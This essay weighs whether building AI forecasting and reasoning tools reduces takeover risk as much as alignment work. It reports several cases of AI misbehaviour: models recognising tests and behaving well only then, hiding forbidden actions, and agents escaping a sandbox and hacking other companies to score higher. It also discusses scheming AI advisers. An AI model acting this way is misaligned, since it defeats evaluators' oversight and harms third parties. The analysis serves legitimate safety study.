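In 2025 Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, gave a different reason to be wary of problems where progress is easy to see. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until someone solves it. An illegible problem is obscure or hard to understand, so they are likely to allow the system's release before the problem is solved.

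Dai argues that work on highly legible problems, those that companies already recognize, has low or even negative value. Suppose a company will not release a model that gives instructions for making weapons. An engineer who fixes this problem a month early may bring the release forward by a month, which leaves a month less for everyone working on problems the company hasn't noticed. Dai thinks it is often best to make an illegible problem legible, and considers this almost as good as solving it.

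Dai attributes a counterargument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People may have to solve a legible problem, such as getting current models to behave, before they have the knowledge and skills to solve a more obscure one.

Dai's argument counts less against reasoning tools than against much alignment research. No company is waiting for better forecasting software before it releases its next model, so improving the software removes no obstacle to the release. A tool that helped officials understand a neglected danger would do what Dai recommends. But Dai was particularly concerned with philosophical problems, whose answers are hard to check. A tool that does well on questions with clear answers may help little with these.

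### Interpretability teams that chose tractable work

Two leading teams in interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside AI systems, have recently and openly chosen more tractable work. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team at the AI company Anthropic had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates more on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining those mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team does not think them reliable enough to be the main defence.

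*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these translators. One language model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. When the researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods because the training does not directly reward true descriptions.

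This is a clear preference for tractable work, but Lindsey also argues that the work has become more relevant. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so problems are harder to catch by reading their output. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The work is now urgent, and that is a much better reason to do it than tractability alone.

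Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, partly because its own measurements had been misleading. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. They improved the standard scores for how accurately those parts reproduced the original activity, but did not know what a lower error meant or how low it needed to be. They learned far more from trying to use the method. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from the simpler parts would handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not.

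The team now looks for measurable "proxy tasks" that track progress toward the real goal. For each one, the researchers ask whether success would make them believe they were closer to that goal. A case from Anthropic shows how a measure can fail this check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

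Some readers saw the approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a retreat. One commenter complained that large parts of AI safety had become "marginalist" and no longer aimed at the kind of understanding that could solve alignment. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginal improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially. People who think that only a fundamental breakthrough can prevent catastrophe will see the streetlight effect in almost any work that produces results this year.

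Judgements about tractability can also go out of date. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers gave up too early on studying neurons, the basic units of a neural network. They believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, partly because of examples Cammarata helped to publish and now thinks he misread. In a preliminary audit of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neurons' roles have one main job and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He presents this as a working hypothesis, but if it is right, the team at Anthropic has moved away from full understanding just as it was becoming easier.

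### Whether reasoning tools are better lit than alignment

The early steps of AI-for-reasoning work are unusually easy to measure. Researchers can check forecasts against what happens, and an AI system cannot predict next month's share prices any better by recognising that it is taking a test. Alignment researchers have a harder task because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a concern raised by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies that sell reasoning tools can also count their users, but having many users at drug companies is evidence of commercial demand, not of any effect on AI risk.

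Nobody in either field can count averted catastrophes. Alignment researchers can measure how well a method works on today's models, but they have to guess whether it will work on far more capable ones. Tool-builders likewise have to guess whether the later steps in their theory of change will work, even if they can measure a tool's accuracy. Tool-building is therefore easier to measure mostly in its early stages, which makes it easier for tool-builders to mistake early progress for progress against the risk.

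Safety-minded builders who choose problems because progress is easy to measure may work on the tools where their counterfactual impact is smallest. Qureshi expects companies to build forecasting tools anyway, and those tools' answers are also the easiest to check, while good answers about ethics are hard to recognise.

The tools built so far fit the streetlight effect reasonably well. Forecasting and literature search, which have benchmarks and paying customers, have mature products, while most negotiation tools are still ideas. But we would expect the same pattern if people had sensibly started with what the technology could already do. The Future of Life Foundation's competition asked entrants to assess, among other things, whether eggs are good for you. That is a reasonable way to develop a method, provided that the developers go on to use it on questions that bear on AI risk.

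Google DeepMind's test for a proxy task is useful here. Suppose the error of the best forecasting system halves next year. People who already thought officials act on forecasts would expect somewhat better decisions, but people who doubted it would have no reason to change their minds. A government department could get better evidence by giving the system to half of its teams, chosen at random, and checking whether those teams dropped failing plans sooner than the others. A builder could also decide at the outset what would count as failure, for instance that after two years no official has changed a decision because of the tool.

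## Whether the work attracts people because it is enjoyable

A good accuracy score can mislead even someone who cares only about reducing the risk. The charge is also that many people choose AI-for-reasoning work because they enjoy it, and then persuade themselves that it is important. Marcus Abramovitch, the former top Manifold forecaster, makes this claim most fully in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, which he published on 25 April 2026 after keeping it in draft for three years.

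### Forecasting as a game

In a passage headed "Feels Useful When It Isn't", Abramovitch calls forecasting "a very insidious trap". He enjoys board games and bughouse, a four-player form of chess, but doesn't pretend that learning their strategy makes the world better. Forecasting, he says, gives people similar pleasures and the feeling that they are improving the world's reasoning. He thinks it suits effective altruists and the overlapping community of "rationalists", who try to think more accurately, because it lets them bet on their beliefs and be right when others are wrong. Someone who moves the odds on an AI question from 57% to 53% can assume that this will lead to better decisions somewhere. His other examples are a market on whether it would itself attract an odd or even number of traders, and one on whether somebody would find a girlfriend by the end of the year.

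Abramovitch also thinks forecasting has become part of the community's culture, like living in group houses. He contrasts this with giving away a tenth of one's income, which members do because they expect it to do good. If he is right, funders may keep paying for forecasting without checking carefully whether it works.

Other forecasters had described the same attraction two years earlier. *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced that Open Philanthropy had made forecasting an official funding area. One commenter on the announcement complained that thousands of effective altruists knew forecasting only from competitions designed to be fun, and thought this was why they seldom discussed whether the forecasts reached anyone who could use them. In the same discussion, Eli Lifland, who later helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, admitted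 that he had been "somewhat addicted" to the forecasting site Metaculus and then to Manifold. He had spent more time on them than he would endorse on reflection, though he thought they might mostly have replaced something worse, such as social media. He agreed with readers who called forecasting "nerd-sniping", slang for distracting technically minded people with a problem they can't resist, and said he found climbing a leaderboard far more addictive than ordinary work.

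In 2026 a forecaster at the Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to organisations, partly agreed with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The forecaster finds that some forecasting sharpens the mind, but tries to forecast only when paid because it can be a distraction.

Many people do not find forecasting fun. In *What stands in the way of you doing more forecasting*, a thread that asked people why they had stopped, one person had lost interest in Metaculus because it was hard to tell how well they were doing. Another found that researching a question to add one number to the crowd's average was rarely worth the effort, and preferred to write blog posts. A contributor to *Why is EA so enthusiastic about forecasting* had entered a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity with high hopes and become frustrated. That person now forecasts as "a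 fun thing I do on the side", which is roughly the role Abramovitch thinks forecasting should have.

Game-like features such as leaderboards may explain why someone spends an evening on Manifold, but they don't explain why effective altruists valued forecasting in the first place. A commenter on Tereick's announcement pointed out that effective altruists were interested in forecasting long before anyone built a site with leaderboards, and thought the level of interest had changed little in a decade.

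Most of these people were also describing what it is like to make predictions, which is not the job of people who build AI tools. A programmer who writes fact-checking software isn't trying to beat a market, and in an AI forecasting system the software makes the predictions, which is the part that players enjoy. Abramovitch told a reader that he was mostly criticising forecasting in the style of Philip Tetlock, in which many people each give a quick estimate and someone combines the numbers. In the 2024 comment that described his own compulsion, Lifland similarly put AI products for forecasting and reasoning, such as Elicit, at the top of the forecasting grants that excited him.

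Builders could still have pleasures of their own. ForecastBench gives them a leaderboard, and many programmers like making things that work.

### What builders and funders say about their reasons

In August 2022, staff at Ought, the research lab where Elicit began, took questions on an effective altruist forum, and a reader asked why their approach was better than working directly on alignment. They did not claim that it was, but thought that different teams should try different approaches and that the choice depended largely on the problem and on what suited the team.

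Ought wanted AI systems to reason in steps that people could check and endorse. To develop such a method, it needed people who cared about good reasoning and had hard problems to apply it to. Its product, Elicit, brought them in, and this was the first reason for building it. The staff doubted that they would have built a product if they had been working on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. Their second reason was that "as a team we just like building things". They also said that a product gave them better feedback, and that helping researchers gave them a concrete goal while the longer-term effects remained distant. They hoped that other developers would copy a safer design out of self-interest if it could compete with ordinary AI systems.

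Critics can fairly quote the remark about liking to build things, but it shows only that enjoyment was one of several reasons. Another was the need for users, which would have applied equally to a team that found software tedious. Ought also considered Elicit a way of doing alignment research, so it did not see itself as giving up alignment for something more agreeable. We can't tell whether enjoyment was decisive without knowing what the team would have done if its other reasons had turned out to be wrong.

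Forethought's case for the field is similarly ambiguous. In its 2025 appendices, Forethought prefers speeding up protective uses of AI to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because it is easier and "more cooperative". Nearly everyone welcomes a useful new tool, while people who try to slow a technology down have to fight those who want it. Avoiding that fight is a practical advantage, because opponents can stop a project, but it also makes the job more pleasant, since few people enjoy years of conflict with powerful companies. Someone could choose the cooperative work for either reason and give the same public explanation. Forethought's comparison gives no reason to prefer this work to alignment research, though, because companies rarely oppose alignment research either.

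Other people in the field give reasons unrelated to fun. In *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*, Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that he entered the field largely because people were making very strong claims about AI's effects and he wanted to examine them more rigorously. Replying in 2022 to *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere described forecasting as a way to improve his models of the world, with probabilities as a tool for discarding inaccurate models. Tereick confirmed that Open Philanthropy had made some of its forecasting grants to inform its own decisions.

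Rosenberg opened his defence by declaring his conflict of interest, but Abramovitch was unimpressed. He replied that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it, and advised Rosenberg to assume that he would overrate forecasting.

### How people persuade themselves

That advice relies on the psychology of motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) and concluded that people can believe what they want to only if they find a justification that would seem reasonable to an impartial observer. But when they want a particular conclusion, they search their memories and judge the evidence in ways that make such a justification easier to find.

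In one of her own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, heavy and light coffee drinkers did not differ in how convincing they found it. Since everyone read the same article, the women who drank a lot of coffee were probably looking harder for flaws.

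A person who enjoys building reasoning tools may treat the arguments about catastrophic AI risk in the same uneven way. They might ask hard questions about whether a new alignment method will work on more capable systems, but easy ones about whether any official will use their software. Kunda's finding also suggests that the bias will do most damage where evidence is scarce, because plentiful evidence makes a false belief hard to justify. There is so little evidence about averted catastrophes that both tool-builders and alignment researchers can easily find a respectable argument for their work.

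In *Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence* (2016), Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, imagines someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. On learning that the listener cares about human welfare, this person replies that giving to the opera is also the best way to improve that. Lewis thinks we should be suspicious, because the best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even if the two standards tend to agree.

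Suppose an engineer could do any of ten kinds of work, and how much they would enjoy each is unrelated to how much risk it would reduce. The chance that their favourite would also reduce the most risk is one in ten. If a hundred such engineers each said that their favourite would reduce the most risk, about ninety of them would be wrong.

However, people often come to like work because they believe it matters, and in that case the enjoyment did not cause the belief. Suppose a programmer built forecasting websites for fun in 2015 and concluded around 2023 that they were vital to surviving AI. There is more reason to suspect that enjoyment influenced this programmer's belief than that of someone who took up the work after years of worrying about AI. Enjoyment can also be a sign of skill, which directly affects how much good a person does.

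Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting software, is an interesting case. In his 2024 debate with Lifland, which Gooen and Lifland (2024), in *Is Forecasting a Promising EA Cause Area?*, continued as a podcast, he was most enthusiastic about ambitious projects that would rely heavily on software. That looks like the convergence Lewis warned about. But Gooen also thought that the typical project in the field was not very good, and said that if he had $50 million to spend on it he would begin by working out which projects deserved the money. Someone protecting a favourite conclusion would have less reason to invite that inquiry. (Lifland replied that research on priorities can seem more useful in advance than it turns out to be, and that people learn a great deal by trying things.)

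### What enjoyment is good for

Defenders of the work can accept that they enjoy it and argue that this makes them more effective. Career advisers use the term "personal fit" for how well someone is likely to do in a particular job. In 2001 Timothy Judge and colleagues combined 312 samples of workers and estimated a moderate correlation, about 0.30, between job satisfaction and job performance. Part of that correlation may arise because people enjoy what they are good at.

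Enjoyment also affects how long people stay. Suppose an engineer believes that a unit of direct risk work reduces three times as much risk as a unit of work on reasoning tools. She would produce two units a year building tools, which she loves, and one unit a year in alignment research, which she finds miserable. Alignment research still wins each year, by three to two. But if she would last six years as a tool-builder and burn out after three as an alignment researcher, the totals are:

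- building tools: 2 × 1 × 6 = 12
- alignment research: 1 × 3 × 3 = 9

So she would do more good by building tools. But if a unit of alignment research reduced thirty times as much risk, the totals would be 12 for tools and 90 for alignment research, and no likely difference in her enthusiasm would make up for that. Fit can settle the choice between two jobs of roughly similar importance, but not between jobs whose importance differs this much.

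A builder who appeals to personal fit also needs to know how well they would do at other work. Someone who has spent three months on an alignment project and done it badly has some evidence. If they have never tried, they may be mistaking familiarity for fit, and could find out with a short trial.

Ought's point about feedback is limited in a similar way. A contributor to *Why is EA so enthusiastic about forecasting* suggests that forecasters improve because they can adjust their assumptions after a failed prediction, but notes that Tetlock's research used short-term questions with probabilities between about 5% and 95%. The skill may therefore not carry over to questions such as whether AI will kill everyone within 80 years. Likewise, users of a research tool will complain if it invents a citation, but not if it fails to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

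Enjoyment can also attract people to direct risk work. Alignment research is full of absorbing puzzles, and the leading AI companies offer alignment researchers high pay and prestigious jobs. Lifland guessed, very roughly, that 30–60% of people working full-time in AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time. If so, the two fields draw on people with similar abilities, and perhaps a similar weakness for hard problems and visible scores. A critic who counts enjoyment specifically against work on reasoning tools would have to show that it distorts people's choices more there than in alignment, and nobody seems to have tried to show this.

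Critics have interests too. Abramovitch works at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to help AI automate the economy, and believes his work there is very important for AI safety. That belief deserves the same scrutiny as a tool-builder's belief in tools. He also makes grants and spends much of his free time on animal welfare, which could benefit if funders lost interest in forecasting. However, his reputation as a forecaster gives him a reason to defend forecasting.

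### Finding out what moves people

No published survey appears to measure why people enter AI-for-reasoning work. The evidence about enjoyment consists of remarks people volunteered in online discussions, mostly about prediction markets. Lifland's admission is credible because he had little to gain by it, but it doesn't show how common his experience is. A superforecaster who makes grants at Founders Pledge, which funds such work, had the informed impression that effective altruists' enthusiasm for forecasting had "outrun our rigorous thinking about its usefulness".

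Asking people for their motives would not settle the matter, because they may not know them. In one study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned the position of the stockings when asked for their reasons.

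A better survey would have people separately rate several kinds of work they could do on how much they would enjoy it, how good they would be at it and how much risk it would reduce. If the enjoyment ratings predicted their choices much better than the risk ratings did, that would support the charge. The survey would also need to include alignment researchers and people who had left either field. Leaving out those who had left would exclude people who enjoyed building tools but quit because they saw no benefit, and so would overstate how attached the original group was to the work.

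Builders' behaviour may be better evidence of their motives than anything they say. One sign is whether they set a condition for stopping before they see the results, and whether they keep to it. An experiment by Tetlock, described in Kunda's review, gives a reason to set the condition early. People who knew before reading the evidence in a criminal case that they would have to justify their verdicts were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. Learning that they would have to do so only after reading the evidence did not help.

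The condition must also be one the builder could fail. A team's promise to stop if nobody uses its software means little when drug companies are already paying for it. The Forecasting Research Institute has targets for how often prominent publications cite its research, and Rosenberg admits to "genuine uncertainty" about whether the research will have enough impact. Citations are some evidence that people notice the work, but a growth target does not commit anyone to stop, and an official can cite a forecast without acting on it.

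In a few cases, people have given something up. Before Elicit, Ought built Ergo, a programming library for combining people's forecasts with the output of statistical models. The team stopped developing it after concluding that, for many questions, the difficulty lay in the research and reasoning behind a forecast. People who cared only about building things could have kept improving Ergo, although the team did move on to another piece of software. Lifland changed what he worked on because he had come to expect more from thinking deeply about how AI might develop than from collecting numerical predictions.

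Keeping track of the hours a project takes is a smaller sign of the same attitude, since someone who is mainly enjoying the work has little reason to count them. In a discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the organiser of a yearly survey of AI predictions reported spending 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and estimated that helpers had spent another 20 to 60. The organiser was unsure how much good the survey did and called the decision to repeat it "borderline".

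Funders can also drop work that has a place in the community's culture. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has closed its Forecasting Fund little more than two years after Tereick announced the programme, although the fund made $15.9 million in grants in 2025. Abramovitch was pleased, but he still expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027. One reader thought the change would make those grants more useful, because forecasting projects would presumably now have to meet the same criteria as everything else.

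## How better reasoning tools are supposed to lower the risk

The charge fails if building reasoning tools lowers catastrophic AI risk as much as direct risk work would, regardless of the builders' motives. The argument that it lowers risk that much starts with a claim about why an AI catastrophe would happen.

### Unforced errors

The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", meaning avoidable mistakes. Almost nobody with power wants AI systems to seize control, but Finnveden thinks many powerful people underestimate the chance of it happening, and so may build or release systems they would hold back if they understood the danger.

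He wrote that his probability of a takeover would "more than halve" if he thought people were going to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. (People are well calibrated if about 20% of the things they call 20% likely happen.) He makes a similar argument about human extinction in general, since nearly all powerful people oppose it and he strongly suspects they could stop the few who don't.

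If Finnveden is right, better judgement could reduce the risk a great deal, and few single projects in alignment or governance could hope to halve it. But the halving is his own estimate, with no calculation behind it. It also describes how much less risk he would expect on learning that people will judge it well, which is different from how much making them judge it well would lower the risk. A world whose presidents and chief executives judge takeover risk accurately probably also has better advisers and calmer politics, which would lower the risk in other ways. So it is safer to treat a halving as the most that better beliefs could achieve.

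### Getting the protective tool first

AI systems will probably give good advice eventually, whoever works on them. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden calls this one of the best arguments against working on hard policy questions today, because AI could help people answer them later. He replies that AI may gain the abilities that cause these problems before it gains the ability to analyse them. He therefore favours differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

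Forethought based its 2025 case on the order in which AI capabilities appear. It argued that work on the most profitable applications may bring them forward by only weeks or months, but that when AI is improving fast, even this can let a protective capability appear before a dangerous one instead of after it. By the same reasoning, improving a tool can be worthwhile even if the next generation of models will make the improvement obsolete, as long as it is available during a critical period.

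The size of this effect depends on how close together the tool and the danger would otherwise have arrived. Suppose a tool for checking whether companies are keeping an agreement would otherwise arrive at some point between two years before the danger and two years after it, with every date equally likely. Getting the tool four months sooner puts it ahead of the danger only if it would have come in the first four months after the danger. The chance of that is 4 ÷ 48, or about 8%. If the range is ten years either side, the chance falls to 4 ÷ 240, or about 1.7%. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who expect everything important to happen within a few years.

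### Whether early differences last

A speed-up matters more if its effects persist. Finnveden thinks they may, because good and bad reasoning can both be self-reinforcing. People often accept the truth when they can see it clearly, but people with poor methods can't easily tell which methods are better. They may also welcome a new method only while they expect it to agree with them. For example, before seeing an AI system's forecast of a policy's results, a minister might promise to publish it, but would be much less willing to do so after seeing that it predicted failure.

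Forethought sets out its current position in *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026). AI could help people find out what is true, confuse them unintentionally, or help propagandists mislead them, and Forethought thinks the overall effect could go either way. It expects the early direction to have large consequences, because both good and bad reasoning can reinforce themselves. Good reasoning built on itself during the Scientific Revolution, while cults protect false beliefs by cutting members off from friends who question them. AI adds new ways for this to happen. For example, developers train models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next.

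Continuing to deceive people takes effort and often provokes opposition. People also learn to recognise new tricks. Forethought expects AI to weaken both checks on deception, because machines can easily supply the effort and may change the flow of information faster than people can adapt. It concludes that AI's influence on human reasoning before the period of very rapid AI progress could be "one of the biggest levers we have on navigating this well".

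This argument supports some kinds of tool-building more than others. Finnveden expects much of the work that improves tools in the short run to be irrelevant after a couple of years, because greater computing power or better-funded companies will overtake it. Institutions and customs may last longer. His suggestions include independent bodies that test whether AI systems are truthful, and laws against paying a developer to make its chatbot favour a particular company. He also suggests a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to inform decisions, and compares it to the Congressional Budget Office, which has given the US Congress independent budget estimates since the 1970s.

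### From a tool to a lower risk

A reasoning tool can lower the risk of takeover only if it works, decision-makers adopt it in time, it changes something they believe, the new belief changes a decision, and that decision reduces the risk.

If, to use invented figures, the risk of takeover is 10% and good beliefs would halve it, reasoning tools could lower the risk by at most 5 percentage points. Each step then removes part of that benefit.

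| Step | Share of the benefit that survives | Percentage points left |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works on the questions that matter | 80% | 4 |
| Decision-makers adopt it in time | 25% | 1 |
| It changes what they believe | 50% | 0.5 |
| The belief changes a decision | 40% | 0.2 |
| The decision changes the risk | 50% | 0.1 |

There is a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) that a working tool is in use in time, and the remaining steps reduce its effect to a tenth of the full amount (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). The risk falls from 10% to 9.9%.

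That is a long way below the ceiling, but it is still a lot. If a takeover killed everyone alive, a reduction of 0.1 points would save about eight million lives on average. It could also compare well with direct risk work. If 300 people built the tools, they would have reduced the risk by an average of a three-thousandth of a point each, the same as 3,000 alignment and governance researchers who together reduced it by a whole point. (A proper comparison would be at the margin and would count only counterfactual impact.)

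In the table's example, making the tool perfect would raise the total only from 0.1 to 0.125 points, while doubling the chance of timely adoption would raise it to 0.2. Whether the tool works is the easiest factor for builders to measure, but improving it would add the least to the total.

### Questions with no answer key

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes "ambient superforecasting", in which anyone could get an excellent forecast as easily as they now search the web. AI systems already forecast almost this well on benchmark questions. But those questions are mostly about events whose outcomes will be known within months, and a leader deciding whether to release a dangerous system needs forecasts of unprecedented events.

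Finnveden explains that the further ahead a prediction looks, the fewer results there are to train an AI system on. To train a system to predict tomorrow's news, developers can use vast numbers of questions that other AI systems write and score. For events one to twelve months away there are fewer results, though probably enough to show which kinds of reasoning tend to succeed. For events more than a year away there are none, so developers have to rely on people's judgement of whether the reasoning is good.

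He suggests using the medium-term questions to test methods of forecasting. If arguments from analogy did badly there, for instance, a long-range forecaster could give them less weight. Researchers could also train a model only on text written more than three years ago, or even thirty, and ask it to predict what followed. This is harder than it sounds because publishers update old articles in ways that reveal later events. Both methods might improve long-range forecasts, but neither can show that what works for predicting elections or inflation also works for predicting AI systems far more capable than people.

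Another danger is that AI gets better at other tasks before it gets better at helping people reason. One reader of *The good, the bad and the ugly* complained that AI was advancing rapidly in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers quickly, but still couldn't be trusted to judge whether a paper in an unfamiliar field had reached reasonable conclusions. If that continues, these capabilities will arrive in the opposite order from the one proponents want. Forethought itself concedes that technology might change too quickly for people to keep up, even with the best tools.

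AI takeover poses a further problem, because the AI system giving advice may itself be scheming to take over. Finnveden proposes experiments in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible and other people try to spot the deception. If those people accept terrible forecasts, decision-makers should assume that a scheming system could fool them too.

Some products are not aimed at questions of this kind. In 2024 Finnveden said that automating highly structured literature reviews, such as those that combine randomised trials of medical treatments, was too narrow for his purposes. Elicit now offers drug companies something close to this.

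### Slow institutions

Reasoning tools only help if people use them, and past projects have often struggled to reach the people who make decisions. Forethought's *AI for AI for epistemics* says that the main obstacle two years earlier was the quality of AI models, but that by 2026 a larger one was that nobody had put in the work to build the tools. As AI takes over more of that work, Forethought expects getting people to adopt and trust the right tools to become a larger part of the difficulty.

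Governments are particularly slow to adopt AI. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) reported that private-sector job advertisements in the United States were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that might regulate AI companies. The causes included a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules and old computer systems. Employees also had little to gain if a new tool worked and something to lose if it failed. Forethought expected the gap between government and business to widen.

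Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal AI adoption had become faster and broader in recent years, but that a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of the use. Overall adoption is weak evidence about the use of reasoning tools, since an agency can use AI heavily to answer letters without consulting it about AI policy.

Slow adoption is an objection to the work, but also a reason to do it early. Qureshi points out that the technology behind mRNA vaccines had been shown to work by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Starting on the later steps now might shorten a similar delay for reasoning tools. If people wait for good tools to become common, she argues, the tools may come only after AI has reached human level.

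It may also be enough for a small number of people to adopt the tools. Finnveden cares most about decisions at the leading AI companies and in governments. He suggests starting projects inside the companies, whose staff have the best models and know what they need, and expects governments to be harder to work with. Forethought has not settled whether a good outcome requires the whole public to reason better or only the people who already reason best. If a good outcome depends on a few dozen executives and senior officials, their advisers could start using a forecasting tool within a week, without waiting for purchasing rules to change.

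A demonstration might also persuade powerful people to invest in better tools later, even if the demonstrated tool soon became obsolete. Finnveden is only "somewhat into" this idea, because he doesn't know what shapes people's expectations of AI. He acknowledges that forecasting by humans never became widespread. He guesses that good forecasting habits are useful, but not useful enough to let an outsider beat experienced professionals, and that professions change slowly. AI forecasting may spread more easily, since people are used to grading AI systems with numbers and organisations will have many other reasons to adopt AI.

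But tools adopted in a rush could do harm. Forethought warns that agencies which avoid AI for years may install it quickly after a crisis, with less time for testing. They would then have the tool in time but might still act on bad advice from it.

### What changes people's minds

People who consult a forecast can still ignore it. A commenter on Forethought's article suggested that most of the task of improving society's reasoning may be getting people to want accurate beliefs. When people feel threatened or can't tell what is true, they tend to say and believe what keeps them in good standing with their allies rather than look for evidence, which limits how much better evidence can help.

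Events can be more persuasive than evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. People had been warning about AI for a decade. It is hard to believe that Altman would have reacted as strongly if a forecasting tool had raised its estimate of the probability of such an incident from 15% to 25%.

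Forecasts could still help people interpret an incident once it has their attention, for example by estimating how likely a worse one is within a year. They would matter most if a catastrophe came without smaller incidents to learn from first.

### Racing with open eyes

The most serious objection is that companies and countries may understand the danger and race anyway. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said at Davos that a slower pace would probably be better, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. By the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask for an international way to slow AI development. They cited the competitive pressure that stopped any one company from slowing down alone.

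Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found the same mixture of alarm and helplessness in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But their companies kept building more powerful systems. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

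Governments may accept even more danger than companies do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for this kind of behaviour. In the experiment, unsafe actions brought larger immediate rewards and moved a player ahead faster, but raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players took more of these actions when they were behind, even though they bore the whole risk themselves. A country that builds a dangerous AI system imposes most of the risk on everyone else, so it has even less reason to be careful.

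Finnveden anticipated this objection. He thinks a government that took the risk of takeover seriously would stop the race between its own companies, leaving only the race between countries. He is fairly optimistic that countries would also find a way to stop if all of them put the risk at 20% or more.

A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows why the level of belief could matter and why it might not be enough. Two countries each value winning the race at 100, sharing a cautious outcome at 80, losing to the other at 40 and an AI takeover at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of takeover is the same whether one country races or both do.

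| Risk of takeover each country believes in | Rival's choice | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Holds back | 95 | 80 |
| 5% | Races | 66.5 | 38 |
| 30% | Holds back | 70 | 80 |
| 30% | Races | 49 | 28 |

If two rival countries both put the risk at 5%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though they would prefer that both hold back. If they put the risk at 30%, each does better by holding back, but only if the other does too. Better beliefs therefore make a stable agreement possible but don't guarantee one, because each side still needs to know that the other will keep it. Bessent's remark shows what happens when one side is sure that the other won't.

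Better judgement about the value of winning could have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argue that winning is less likely to give a country a decisive advantage than supporters of racing often assume. When they reduce the expected benefit accordingly, racing is no longer the best response to every choice the rival might make. The same happens in the model above if the value of winning falls from 100 to 80, because racing against a cautious rival would then be worth only 76, even at a 5% risk.

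More accurate information can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, models states competing to deploy a powerful but dangerous military technology. In the model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are nearly level have a stronger reason to cut corners on safety. A forecasting tool that showed Washington and Beijing exactly how close the race was could therefore raise the risk.

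### Tools aimed at the incentives

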